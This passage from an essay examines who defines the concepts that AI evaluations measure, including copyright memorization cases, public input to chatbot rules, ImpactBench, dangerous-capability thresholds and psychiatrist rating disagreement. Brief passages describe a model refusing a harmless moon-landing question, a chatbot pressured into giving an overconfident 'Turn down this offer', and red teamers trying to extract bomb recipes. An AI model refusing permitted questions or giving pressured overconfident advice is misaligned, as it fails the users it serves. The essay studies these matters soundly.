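Getty obtained permission to appeal in December 2025. It argues that something can be an "infringing copy" even if no one made an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025). The judge who granted permission said the question could have far-reaching consequences for AI models and software generally. If Getty wins on this point, how much a model has memorized might no longer matter for this kind of claim, since the model could be an infringing copy without storing any copyrighted work.

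Even then, the outcome could depend on how people use the model. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, notes that British users import the weights only when they download the model. When they use the web version, the weights stay on servers abroad, so that version would presumably not infringe. The weights are the same in both cases, so measuring them could not reveal this difference.

### One photograph, two answers

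The two courts applied different laws to different models, and GEMA had better evidence than Getty. Haviv and colleagues report that Getty got Stable Diffusion to reproduce its trademark by copying the exact grammar and structure of real Getty captions, whereas GEMA simply asked for song lyrics.

In 2023, Carlini and his colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", and it produced a grainy, slightly shifted version of a photograph of her from the training data. Carlini has said that this can't be due to chance, and that the model must somehow have stored the picture.

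Under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, Stable Diffusion is a copy of that photograph. The Munich court would probably agree, because a short, natural prompt brings out a recognizable version. On the London judge's reasoning, the model holds no copy, because the weights contain only learned patterns. But her finding was about Getty's works, and she might have reached a different conclusion about a picture that is this easy to reproduce. Haviv and colleagues would ask whether the output resembles protected parts of the photograph. Lotz's face and hairstyle aren't the photographer's creation, but the lighting, framing and focus may be.

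The Munich definition is easier to test, because an evaluator can observe whether a simple request brings out a recognizable version of the work. There is no agreed sign that a model "stores" a work, since nobody can read the weights directly. This gives evaluators a reason to prefer the Munich definition, but it doesn't make that definition the better interpretation of copyright law.

Both papers have authors from law as well as computer science. Involving lawyers clarified the question but didn't produce a single answer, because the lawyers disagree too.

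### How many times may a tester ask?

The same Munich court ruled on memorization again on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. The case concerned the music of six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) reports that Suno admitted the songs were in its training data. The court again found that the models contained the works. The Freelance, a newsletter from a branch of a journalists' union with an interest in the outcome, adds in *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) that the court compared the models to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some detail but remain recognizable.

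GEMA's prompts gave a song's title, lyrics and musical style, and in some cases GEMA repeated them more than 100 times. Suno called this complex prompting and argued that it made the user responsible for any similarity. The court disagreed. It held that the prompts were simple and open-ended, and that the model's design and memorized data had determined the music, rather than the prompts. Lyrics in a prompt restrict a melody's rhythm somewhat but don't specify the tune.

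A tester who asks only once could therefore badly underestimate what this court would accept as evidence. But if someone generates 100 songs in a given style and keeps the closest match, a simple tune might turn up by chance. Haviv and colleagues suggest asking whether similar outputs would arise without access to the original. A tester could check this by giving the same prompts to a model trained without the songs. If that model produces the refrain of "Mambo No. 5" just as often, the refrain is probably too generic to be strong evidence of copying.

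Suno can appeal. The EU's Court of Justice is also due to consider memorization in a case the Hungarian publisher Like Company brought against Google over its Gemini chatbot. Bristows expected the advocate general's non-binding opinion to come in September 2026. The Munich court had declined to refer the OpenAI case to the Court of Justice because it thought European law was already clear.

### What a developer should test in the meantime

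A developer can reduce regurgitation without changing the model, for example by refusing certain prompts or checking each answer against a database of copyrighted works. If a chatbot's filter blocked every request for song lyrics, a test of the finished product would find no regurgitation. Haviv and colleagues want evaluators to assess copyright at the level of outputs, so by their standard this would be a very good result. The company might still be liable in Munich, because the court treats storage in the model as itself an infringement. A company that operates in Germany should therefore run the test both with the filter on and with it off.

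Besides the question about access to the original, Haviv and colleagues propose asking whether an output is substantially similar to protected expression, whether the similarity is literal or non-literal, and whether it persists across different prompts. Identifying a work's protected expression is a legal task that a string-matching program can't do. An evaluator who adopts these questions therefore needs a lawyer before building the test and again afterwards to interpret the scores.

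Existing benchmarks cover parts of this. Some test for verbatim reproduction of text, and others test whether an image generator produces a recognizable character when the prompt doesn't name it. Still others count how often a model refuses requests for copyrighted material, which measures its refusal behavior more than what it has memorized. Haviv and colleagues say developers should treat all such results as signals about where to reduce risk, and never as findings of infringement.

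### Asking people before anyone sues

Courts rule on a definition only after somebody has brought a case, and they hear mainly from the two sides. A standards body can start earlier and ask more people. US law makes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) responsible for advancing research on how to measure and assess AI. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary* describes a three-day online event in June 2021 with three keynote speeches and 12 panels, including one on measuring "Concepts that are Complex, Contextual, and Abstract".

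The opening panel suggested measuring what matters rather than what is easy to measure, and paying attention to what customers want and worry about. Its speakers came from IBM, Anthropic, the European Commission, the US Department of Defense, the military research agency DARPA, and MITRE, which does research for the US government. None came from a consumer group or a community that AI systems affect. The second panel, on past evaluations, consisted entirely of NIST staff, and the same people formed the third, on future work by NIST and "the community".

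Other participants could comment in an online chat. One pointed out something the panelists hadn't mentioned, which is that test data goes out of date. For example, a collection of text from the 1920s would be a poor starting point for analysing how people spoke in 2020. In another discussion, participants said that evaluators need to think about who benefits from AI. Comments like these are easy to collect, but a chat channel gives commenters no power over what happens next.

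Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that the people who devise new tests should ideally work in the same place as the model's developers. They do need to know what the model can do, but this arrangement makes it harder for anyone outside the company to take part. The same panel raised the possibility of third parties carrying out "glass-box" testing, which uses tests based on a system's internal structure. That would give outsiders some of the insiders' knowledge without making them employees.

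Clark also preferred many fairly reliable tests to a few very reliable ones. Having many tests is also useful when a concept is contested, since different tests can use different definitions. Chuck Howell of MITRE pointed to aviation, where engineers have to show that their tools for testing equipment are fit for the job. He said that the tools for investigating why a model produced a particular output often fail this kind of scrutiny.

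Some of the discussion was implicitly about definitions. One panelist distinguished whether a system is trustworthy from whether users trust it. An agency might measure users' trust because a survey makes that easy, but it would then reward a product that wins people's confidence without deserving it. Bill Scherlis of DARPA saw a similar danger in systems that explain themselves fluently, because they can seem more robust than they are.

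NIST can influence research considerably through the tests it runs. In an early face recognition evaluation, it gave developers part of its data and kept the rest hidden for a supervised test, so nobody could tune a system to the answers. Its long-running conference on text retrieval has produced hundreds of test collections, each with documents, queries and judgments of which documents are relevant. Ellen Voorhees of NIST said that shared evaluations like these can turn a modest public investment into a much larger amount of research. The people who choose the task and judge what is relevant therefore help decide what many other researchers work on.

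NIST's staff advised starting with small, solvable problems. One panelist described reducing a task to a stark abstraction to make progress, and expected later evaluations to restore the complexity of the real problem. This approach is reasonable if those later evaluations happen. If they don't, people may keep treating scores from the abstract version as measures of the real task.

### Rules about what needs testing at all

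A regulator can influence measurement before anyone has defined a concept, by deciding which systems need an assessment. At the NIST workshop, Salvatore Scalzo presented the AI law that the European Commission had proposed two months earlier. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk. It left most uses unrestricted, required disclosure when people might mistake a bot for a person, and banned some uses, such as social credit scoring. High-risk uses, such as medical devices and recruitment, had to be assessed against the law's requirements.

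Under that scheme, the railway company's tool for ranking applicants would have needed an assessment, while a program that suggests captions for holiday photos probably wouldn't. Even if a person harmed by the caption program could define the harm very well, the law might not require the developer to measure it. Deciding where to draw the line between the categories therefore also affects what is measured, and people who join only when the tests are being written are too late to take part in that decision.

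A company can meet a regulator's requirements and still be liable under a court's definition. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose certain information. In the Suno case, the Munich court took the view that the model contained six songs the developer had no right to, and held that complying with the Act's transparency duties doesn't by itself remove liability for copyright infringement.

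## What have AI laboratories, institutes and public-interest groups tried?

Courts and regulators can impose a definition on a company, but usually AI companies and research groups decide for themselves whom to ask. Their early choices were informal. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic proposed that an AI model should be "helpful, honest, and harmless", partly because the words are simple and memorable. According to *Desired behaviors*, a study of ethics in machine learning, other developers, including OpenAI and DeepMind, adopted the list with small changes. Annotators at several companies were soon judging models by criteria that a few researchers had chosen.

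### A constitution written by vote

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked a sample of Americans how a chatbot should behave and trained a model on the answers. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, believe this was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public. The training method, Constitutional AI, starts from a written list of principles called a constitution. A model compares two responses to the same prompt, picks the one that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and learns from many such choices.

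The sample of 1,002 adults was representative of the US by age, gender, income and geography. The team couldn't balance it by race because it depended on the survey company's demographic tools. It also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, after pilots without this filter had data problems. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own statements after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation.

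The moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful remarks. They also removed requests that this kind of training can't fulfil, such as "The AI should be up to date with all current events". Removing those requests makes sense for a constitution but not for an evaluation, since anyone can test whether a chatbot knows last week's news.

The team chose among the remaining statements using a formula called group-aware consensus. Software grouped participants who tended to vote alike, which produced two groups, with 708 and 386 members. (The total, 1,094, is more than the reported sample.) A statement's score is the estimated share of the first group that agrees with it, multiplied by the estimated share of the second. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree, the score is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57.

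The team took the top statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, because Anthropic's constitution contained 95. This put the cut-off at 0.723. The example statement would have missed it, even though about 83% of all participants agreed with it. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each to pass.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The formula protects the smaller of the two groups, and a bare majority can't get a statement included. But the groups consist of people who vote alike, and people who share a disability or a religion may be scattered across both. If 2% of each group are blind, and all of them reject a statement that everyone else accepts, the statement still scores 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.96, which equals the highest score any statement actually got.

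About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility and, unlike Anthropic's, included a principle about adapting to people with disabilities. The public also tended to ask for good behaviour where Anthropic forbade bad behaviour.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did about equally well on language and maths tests, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why it was real, while the other declined to answer.

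### Rules from eight conversations

*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind project that relied on discussion, which gives people more room to explain themselves than voting on one-line statements. Between December 2022 and March 2023, 44 people took part in eight online focus groups, two each for women, Latino people, African American people and Southeast Asian people in the United States. Each participant received $150.

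They discussed short dialogues between a user and a chatbot. In one, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot replies that after five years in industry the engineer is "no longer considered underprivileged". One participant worried that such an answer would put people off higher education.

Two of the researchers turned participants' comments into rules. For example, they turned one participant's complaint that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean" into a rule that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. Outside specialists checked whether the rules were faithful to what participants had said. The final list had 38 rules.

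Bergman and colleagues compared the community's rules with those that Anthropic had published for Claude, DeepMind for Sparrow and Meta for Llama 2. They sorted the rules into ten categories, sometimes placing one rule in several. Avoiding harm accounted for 11% of the entries in the community list, compared with 31% for Claude, 38% for Sparrow and 73% for Llama 2. Impartiality accounted for 21% of the community's entries, 4% of Sparrow's, and none of Claude's or Llama 2's. Anthropic's voters also asked for more impartiality, so this finding probably doesn't depend on the method or on these 44 people.

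Other differences are harder to interpret. The community list contains nothing about human rights such as privacy, but DeepMind had restricted the sessions to toxic, hateful or harmful speech about these groups. Its researchers also chose the dialogues, from hundreds they had produced by having one chatbot provoke another. People who have just discussed insults and stereotypes have little reason to propose a rule about privacy. Participants did have some influence over the agenda, because the researchers asked each community in its first session what was missing and used the answers to prepare the second.

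The project produced a method, a list of rules and a comparison. Unlike Anthropic's experiment, it didn't train a model on the result.

### A thousand people and an internal review

OpenAI later consulted about 1,000 people in 19 countries about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains that participants ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts, explained their choices, and wrote criteria for a good answer, all without reading the Model Spec. Using examples instead of the document was probably wise, since the New York participants did much better with sample sentences than with the experts' terminology.

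OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% is a less direct measure of support for the Model Spec than it seems. The document states, for instance, that a model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum", and OpenAI admits that different readings of this rule could lead to different rankings. Participants who preferred another response may have disliked the rule, or GPT-5 may have applied it in a way that OpenAI didn't intend. The percentage combines these two kinds of disagreement, the first conceptual and the second operational.

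Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. It adopted some, deferred others, and set aside the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with the participants and acknowledges that it may have misunderstood what they meant.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the usual procedure for changing the Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and "cross-functional stakeholders" give final approval. These stakeholders appear to be OpenAI's own departments, such as research, product and legal, which is nearly the opposite of what people who run community workshops mean by the word. OpenAI reports making many changes because of public feedback, but the company decides which changes to make.

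### Why a rule is not yet a measure

All three projects collected rules for behaviour. Turning such rules into a definition of what an evaluation should measure takes a good deal more work.

One of the community rules from STELA is that a chatbot should not assume anything about a user's identity, preferences or intentions unless the user has stated it. An evaluator who wants to score this has to decide whether answering a Spanish message in Spanish is an assumption, whether a guess counts if the chatbot phrases it as a question, which test conversations to use, and how many lapses are too many. The rule is still close to a background concept, so two evaluators could claim to be testing it and get very different scores.

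Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether their model followed the public's constitution, so they used existing tests designed for other purposes. The bias test covers disability, and the public's model improved more there than in most other categories. The researchers think this fits the principle about accessibility. But the test measures whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question leaves out necessary information, so a model could pass it and still give answers that a blind person's screen reader garbles.

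Another test compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of Americans of various political leanings. The public's model matched every group slightly less well than the other model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. According to the researchers, this happened because the public had asked for impartiality, so the model declined to give an opinion more often, which made it look less like a person answering a survey. Anyone who took this test as a measure of public input would count those refusals as a sign that the experiment had failed.

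In a comparison by human raters, the public's model scored 0 and the other model 22, but readers can't tell which did better. The paper labels the score "harmfulness" in its table and "harmlessness" in its text, then in the next sentence interprets the result as the other model being slightly more helpful. The difference was barely significant, so it matters little here.

The most direct evidence came from showing the models principles from the public's constitution. The public's model tended to agree with them, and the other model tended not to. But a model can agree with a principle without following it, and in February 2025 *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows a specific principle in its constitution.

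In March 2026 OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of tests meant to cover as many statements as possible from its rules document, the Model Spec, with a small number of scenarios. The Model Spec itself also includes examples of acceptable and unacceptable responses. In one, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and insisting on an ethical justification first would break the rule to "assume best intentions". An evaluator can learn more about what to count from such an example than from the rule alone. The example also shows where people might disagree, since plenty of people who support the rule would make an exception for tobacco.

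People who want to influence scores therefore need to help write the tests as well as the rules. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, which cites STELA, is a step toward this. It combines data collected by communities with the views of domain experts to produce the categories and judgments for evaluating healthcare chatbots.

### An open call for things to measure

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger attempt to let outsiders propose what to evaluate. The project, led from the MIT Media Lab, measures whether chatbots behave in ways that support or undermine people's well-being. It began with a two-day workshop to collect ideas and set priorities, followed by an open call aimed particularly at known experts, researchers and organisations.

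Contributors fill in a template with three parts. They define what they want to measure and give evidence that it matters for human flourishing. They describe a situation that should bring out the behaviour, including what the chatbot does and doesn't know about the user. They also write instructions for a model judge, including examples with and without the behaviour.

The required justification is useful because contributors have to explain why "uses pet names" belongs in a test of emotional dependence, and critics can challenge the explanation. But the template calls for citations to empirical research, which favours people who already publish. According to the project, affected communities can contribute without technical expertise. That is hard to reconcile with a form that requires a literature review and a prompt for a model judge. A teenager who has spent a year confiding in a chatbot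 may know a lot about dependence, but she would probably need a researcher to submit what she knows.

Before submissions enter the benchmark, Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, drafts metrics from each source, and the project's internal experts revise, merge or remove them. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues write in one place that these experts reviewed each metric, and in another that the experts examined a sample. The difference matters a good deal because the current version has 809 metrics.

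Most of the metrics seem to have been adapted from existing work. Three sources (a Stanford taxonomy of harms, a benchmark on risks to children called KORA, and nine evaluations from a platform called Weval) account for 377 of the 809, or 47%. Adapting them meant fitting everything into one format, in which a behaviour is either present or absent. The tens of thousands of weighted criteria that doctors wrote for HealthBench become 20 metrics here. A common format makes comparisons possible, but the score would no longer reflect a doctor's judgment that one mistake should count ten times as much as another.

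Another model tests a chatbot by playing a user for up to six turns and trying to make it fail. In one conversation, the simulated user asks GPT-5.6 Terra for help deciding whether to relocate for a better job. Terra offers a way to compare the options. The user grows impatient and demands a definite answer, and Terra writes, "Turn down this offer." When challenged, Terra says it was too certain and returns to the trade-offs.

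Whether Terra failed depends on whether a later correction cancels an earlier mistake. ImpactBench settles such questions with "interpretive clauses", a few sentences attached to a metric on how the judge should treat conflicting evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote these clauses, which are part of the systematized concept because they determine what counts as taking a decision away from someone. A psychologist who submits a metric on autonomy should want to see the clause as well as the definition.

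Across 48,540 conversations, ten models showed the desirable behaviour 68.7% of the time and avoided the undesirable behaviour 53.1% of the time. The simulated users deliberately applied pressure, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary users encounter such behaviour.

Some of the lowest scores raise questions about the definitions. The models avoided inviting the user to continue the interaction in only 1.7% of the relevant conversations, but the judge may be counting offers such as "Shall I draft that email for you?", which many people would consider polite. On a set of seven metrics about intruding on people's planning, no model passed any of 420 conversations. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues sensibly want to check the rubric and the judge before attributing these scores to the models' behaviour.

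They also asked 19 outside experts to review 18 of the metrics. In 33 assessments of whether the example conversations adequately tested the metric, the experts said yes in 20, were unsure in ten, and said no in three. In ten cases they recommended changing the metric's label. The project used this feedback to refine definitions and examples, so the experts could influence the content, though they saw only about 2% of the metrics.

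Four of the metrics had several expert reviewers for each conversation. Any two reviewers agreed between 44% and 73% of the time, depending on the metric, and they agreed least on whether a chatbot was supporting someone's learning. The model judge matched the majority verdict in 83% of cases, but the reviewers disagreed so often that the majority verdict may have depended on who was on the panel.

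Contributors also gain influence by submitting more metrics. The main results weight every conversation equally, so the Stanford taxonomy, with 149 metrics, counts about ten times as much as a submission with 15. When Archiwaranguprok and colleagues weighted each source equally instead, GPT-5.6 Luna fell from second place to fourth on avoiding undesirable behaviour. They publish both versions and advise readers to look at individual metrics before the totals.

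### Letting one expert write the whole test

Weval, the platform that supplied nine of ImpactBench's sources, gives outsiders more control. Experts write their own evaluations, and Weval runs them on popular models. The Collective Intelligence Project, Anthropic's partner in the 2023 experiment, operates the free service.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* gives the example of an imaginary doctor in Mumbai whose patient has joint pain, fatigue and some hair loss, but is otherwise healthy and well nourished. A chatbot suggests malnutrition and infections linked to poor sanitation, apparently because the patient is Indian, and overlooks autoimmune conditions. On Weval, the doctor could describe such cases and state what a good answer must consider. Another imaginary user, a teacher in rural Montana, could test whether lesson plans rely on having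 a science museum nearby.

The doctor decides what to measure, and no editor changes her criteria before answers are scored. This gives her more power over the definition than participants had in any of the projects above, but nobody else has to agree with her. Another rheumatologist might think that a good answer should rule out infection first, and could write a rival test under the same heading. Having both tests is useful if readers can see both definitions. It is less useful once a ranking hides them, and the Collective Intelligence Project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* describes combining contributions into "composite leaderboards".

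The organisation hopes that hundreds of such tests will reveal gaps that AI companies can't dismiss as rare exceptions, but it gives no examples of a company changing a model in response. Other researchers do use the tests. ImpactBench drew on Weval, but its researchers converted the criteria into their own format and added their own scenarios, so an expert who controls a definition on Weval doesn't control how others use it.

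Weval is unusual in letting people from outside AI start by defining what is measured. The National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025) describes a June 2024 workshop where Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University said that frontline workers and community members rarely get the power to shape how a system is measured, even when they take part in AI projects. He recommended asking them what success would look like before anyone builds the tool.

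### Who defines a dangerous capability?

Dangerous capabilities are the hardest case for wide participation, because very few people have experience of attacking a power grid or making a biological weapon, whereas most have been insulted or given poor advice.

AI companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in their safety frameworks. For example, OpenAI has a "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, and Anthropic has thresholds called CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI says its framework covers the risks from advanced capabilities and the safeguards required as those risks rise. Crossing a threshold can therefore oblige a company to restrict a model. Companies write these frameworks themselves, so the company whose model would be restricted also decides what triggers the restriction.

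Suppose a framework sets its threshold at a model that "can break into well-defended systems". Someone has to decide whether the model must do this alone or may have help from a skilled person. They also have to decide how often it must succeed, since one success in 200 attempts might be too few for a product but enough for a patient criminal. Finally, they need to know which systems are well defended. A security specialist can best answer the last question, but the first two depend partly on whom the company is worried about and how much risk it will accept.

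Experts also disagree about what an evaluation should measure. At the National Academies workshop, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University used the example of phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords. He suggested that an evaluation might focus on "gain of function", or how much more efficient AI makes an attacker. Nearly every modern chatbot would get the same result if tested only on whether it can write a convincing phishing email. Measuring the gain would involve comparing criminals who have the model with criminals who don't, and the gain might be small for experienced gangs and large for beginners.

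Companies bring in outsiders for red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour so that the developer can fix it. Some red-teaming events are open to the public. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI told the same workshop that red teaming by external experts is useful when it comes with clearly stated assumptions and threat models (descriptions of who might attack and how). She also wanted as much disclosure as possible.

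Red teamers may discover a kind of failure that nobody had thought of, which can later change the definition of failure. But if the organisers supply the threat model and decide what counts as a successful attack, the participants are using the organisers' definition. A thousand volunteers trying to extract bomb recipes from a chatbot will produce no evidence about whether it makes lonely people lonelier, even if they care more about that.

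### Running a test and changing its target

An outsider can run a company's test without having any say over what it measures. An external evaluator might find that a model stays below the company's cyber threshold only because the test stops each attempt after an hour. If she controls how the test is run, she can allow ten hours and see what happens. But she might also think the threshold itself is wrong, because it counts only attacks that the model carries out alone, and most real attackers would work alongside it. In that case she needs the authority to change the definition, or at least to publish a result under a different one, rather than more computing time.

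METR had some of this authority when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, because it set its own rule for cheating and could also publish results under other rules. It had no control over what OpenAI would do with the results.

The same distinction applies to the embedded evaluators that AI companies pledged to accept in September 2026. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and should be able to see what outsiders can't, such as earlier versions of a model or unpublished test results. This helps with operational questions. Narayanan complained in 2024 that chatbot evaluators had too little data on real conversations, and proposed new kinds of collaboration to give researchers access to user logs. Embedding evaluators could be one way to provide this access.

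An embedded evaluator may still be unable to redefine anything. If her job is to confirm that the company has applied its own thresholds correctly, she has better access than METR had but less power over what is measured. The pledge would give evaluators more influence over definitions if they could also add tests, report results under a different threshold, and formally object to where a threshold is set. But evaluators who work beside a model's developers, as Jack Clark recommended at the NIST workshop, are likely to adopt the developers' view of what is worth worrying about.

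### Can the public help decide how much risk is acceptable?

There are two objections to wide participation in this area. A realistic test for biological weapons may contain information that would help someone build one, so the company can't show it to a representative sample of the public. Most people also couldn't say whether a given laboratory protocol is dangerous. Both objections are correct, and they justify keeping the test items secret and leaving them to specialists.

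Hanna Wallach, the lead author of the measurement framework, told the National Academies workshop that an evaluator can rank risks by multiplying how undesirable an event is by how probable it is. Specialists have a strong claim to estimate the probability but no special authority on how bad an event would be for the people it happens to, so they shouldn't be left to define every part of what an evaluation measures.

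The second number can change the ranking. Say a company gives a rare attack a probability of 1 in 1,000 and an undesirability of 500, which makes 0.5. A common kind of fraud has a probability of 1 in 10 and an undesirability of 3, which makes 0.3, so the company works on the attack first. If the pensioners who lose their savings would rate the fraud at 8, its score is 0.8 and it comes first. None of them needs to know how the attack works to supply that number. (They might also reject the formula, since multiplying treats a tiny chance of catastrophe as equivalent to a likely nuisance, and many people don't see it that way.)

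At the same workshop, Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, proposed giving affected communities better representation in the development of risk assessments, possibly through advisory councils. A council has an advantage over a survey because its members have time to learn. They could receive a non-secret account of what a capability would allow, question specialists about it, and then say what level of risk would justify holding back a product. A few might get access to confidential results, as jurors and members of parliamentary committees sometimes do.

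OpenAI's experience partly supports the sceptics. OpenAI reports that its participants judged individual responses without necessarily considering wider effects, such as the use of a permissive rule for mass political manipulation. It concluded that it needed more deliberation and expert input before making more consequential changes. But the participants had seen prompts and responses one at a time, and nobody had asked them about mass manipulation. The villagers in Togo also seemed to have nothing to say about data privacy until the researchers found a better way to ask.

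Public input currently has the least influence on the rules with the highest stakes. OpenAI ranks its rules in a hierarchy and says it is less likely to adopt changes from the public to higher-ranking rules. The rules against contributing to catastrophic risks are near the top, where neither users nor developers can override them. A survey of 1,000 people might weaken such rules by accident, which is a good reason to protect them, but not a reason to reject public requests to make them stricter.

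## Who decides when the participants disagree?

The earlier example assumed that the pensioners all rated fraud at 8. Among ten real pensioners, some would say 3 and others 10, and someone would have to decide whether to combine their answers into one number. Inviting more people often makes this harder. Developers with similar training may agree on what "harm" means only because people with other views aren't in the room, and each new kind of participant can bring a view the team hasn't had to consider.

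### Why people disagree

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he has stopped sleeping and no longer sees his friends, and the chatbot suggests exercise and an earlier bedtime. One rater calls this reply harmful and another doesn't.

Two participants may disagree because they lack information. If the message doesn't make clear who wrote it, one may imagine a teenager with nobody to turn to and the other an adult who already has a therapist. They may also read "harmful" differently, if one takes it to mean "likely to cause injury" and the other also counts a missed chance to get help. They may have different experiences, since somebody who was once told to exercise his way out of depression knows how that advice feels. Or their values may conflict, if one wants chatbots to push people towards professional care and the other wants them to leave adults alone.

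Discussion works best when raters disagree because they interpret something differently, since they can write down which interpretation they mean. It helps somewhat when their experiences differ, because people can explain what happened to them and others can learn to notice it. If the raters lack facts about the user, discussion can't supply them, but whoever wrote the test case can add them. Disagreements over values may remain even after long discussion.

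An evaluator can't tell from two scores which of these causes made the raters disagree, but she can remove the causes one at a time. If the raters still disagree after she gives them the user's age and circumstances, defines "harmful", and lets them talk to each other, the most likely explanation is that their values differ.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) looks for causes of this kind in the benchmark that OpenAI built with doctors' checklists. When a case lacked information that somebody could have supplied, the odds that doctors disagreed were 2.55 times as high. If doctors disagreed on 20% of ordinary cases, they would disagree on about 39% of these. Inherently ambiguous cases showed no such increase. People who write test cases can easily fill the gaps, but the gaps explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained.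 Differences between individual doctors were small, though one would expect larger ones if each doctor applied a fixed philosophy.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Psychiatrists judging mental-health advice seemed to apply different philosophies. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies from four AI models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and eating disorders. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the scales and practising on examples together. Each then rated every reply alone, from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

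The main statistic was the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It estimates the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or from error. An ICC of 1 means that all the variation comes from the replies, and by a common convention anything below 0.40 is poor. The researchers also computed Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative when raters agree less than that.

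| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| All eight factors together | 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.147 |

These figures are bad, but they don't mean that the psychiatrists were usually far apart. The ICC also falls when the replies are all about equally good, because there is then little real difference to detect. On average, the ratings of a reply lay about half a point from their mean. Ratings of 3, 4 and 5, for comparison, would give 0.67. Jafari and colleagues stress that disagreement was greatest on suicide, but their table shows slightly more on hallucinations (0.602 points against 0.598). The lowest average, for ADHD, was still 0.461.

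The experts disagreed widely about boundaries, the factor that covered how clear a reply was about the limits of an AI model. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A gave a 4. In interviews, C explained that a high mark required the chatbot to state that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

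Jafari and colleagues attribute such gaps to the three raters' different clinical philosophies. A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. B worried that a cold but safe reply would make a person close the chat and not try again. C emphasized the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot has no access to. The interviews support this explanation, but the evidence for C's consistency is flawed. C gave the highest scores of the three on both harm factors, and the researchers conclude that C saw the most danger. But they also state that 5 was the best score on every factor, which would mean that C saw the least danger.

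The researchers doubt that more discussion would have helped. The psychiatrists had already practised together, longer sessions might produce conformity, and discussion can reveal a right answer only if there is one. B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." I find this convincing about what a chatbot owes its users, but less so about the scores. A rubric could have had separate questions for whether the reply included a statement that it came from an AI and whether it included a recommendation to seek professional help. A and C would probably have given nearly the same answers to both. They would then have disagreed about the definition instead, and other people could have joined that debate. The researchers didn't try this, and they present their study as proof that such disagreement can happen, not as an estimate of how common it is.

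Agreement depends a lot on the question. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support replies on three features. Their agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.80 for the feature labelled Soothe, 0.69 for Reframe and 0.40 for Endorse. The Endorse figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

Raters also reached substantial agreement in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Clinicians helped write the criteria, but the raters were apparently not specialists, since the paper lists the use of domain experts as future work. The agreement shows that people can apply criteria consistently once clinicians have settled them, but not whether a different group of clinicians would have chosen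 the same criteria.

### What averaging hides

The usual remedy for disagreement is to average the ratings. If one rater's ICC is r, the ICC for the average of k raters is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Averaging raises the psychiatrists' ICC from 0.269 to 0.525, and the average of ten raters with an individual ICC of 0.25 would have an ICC of 0.77.

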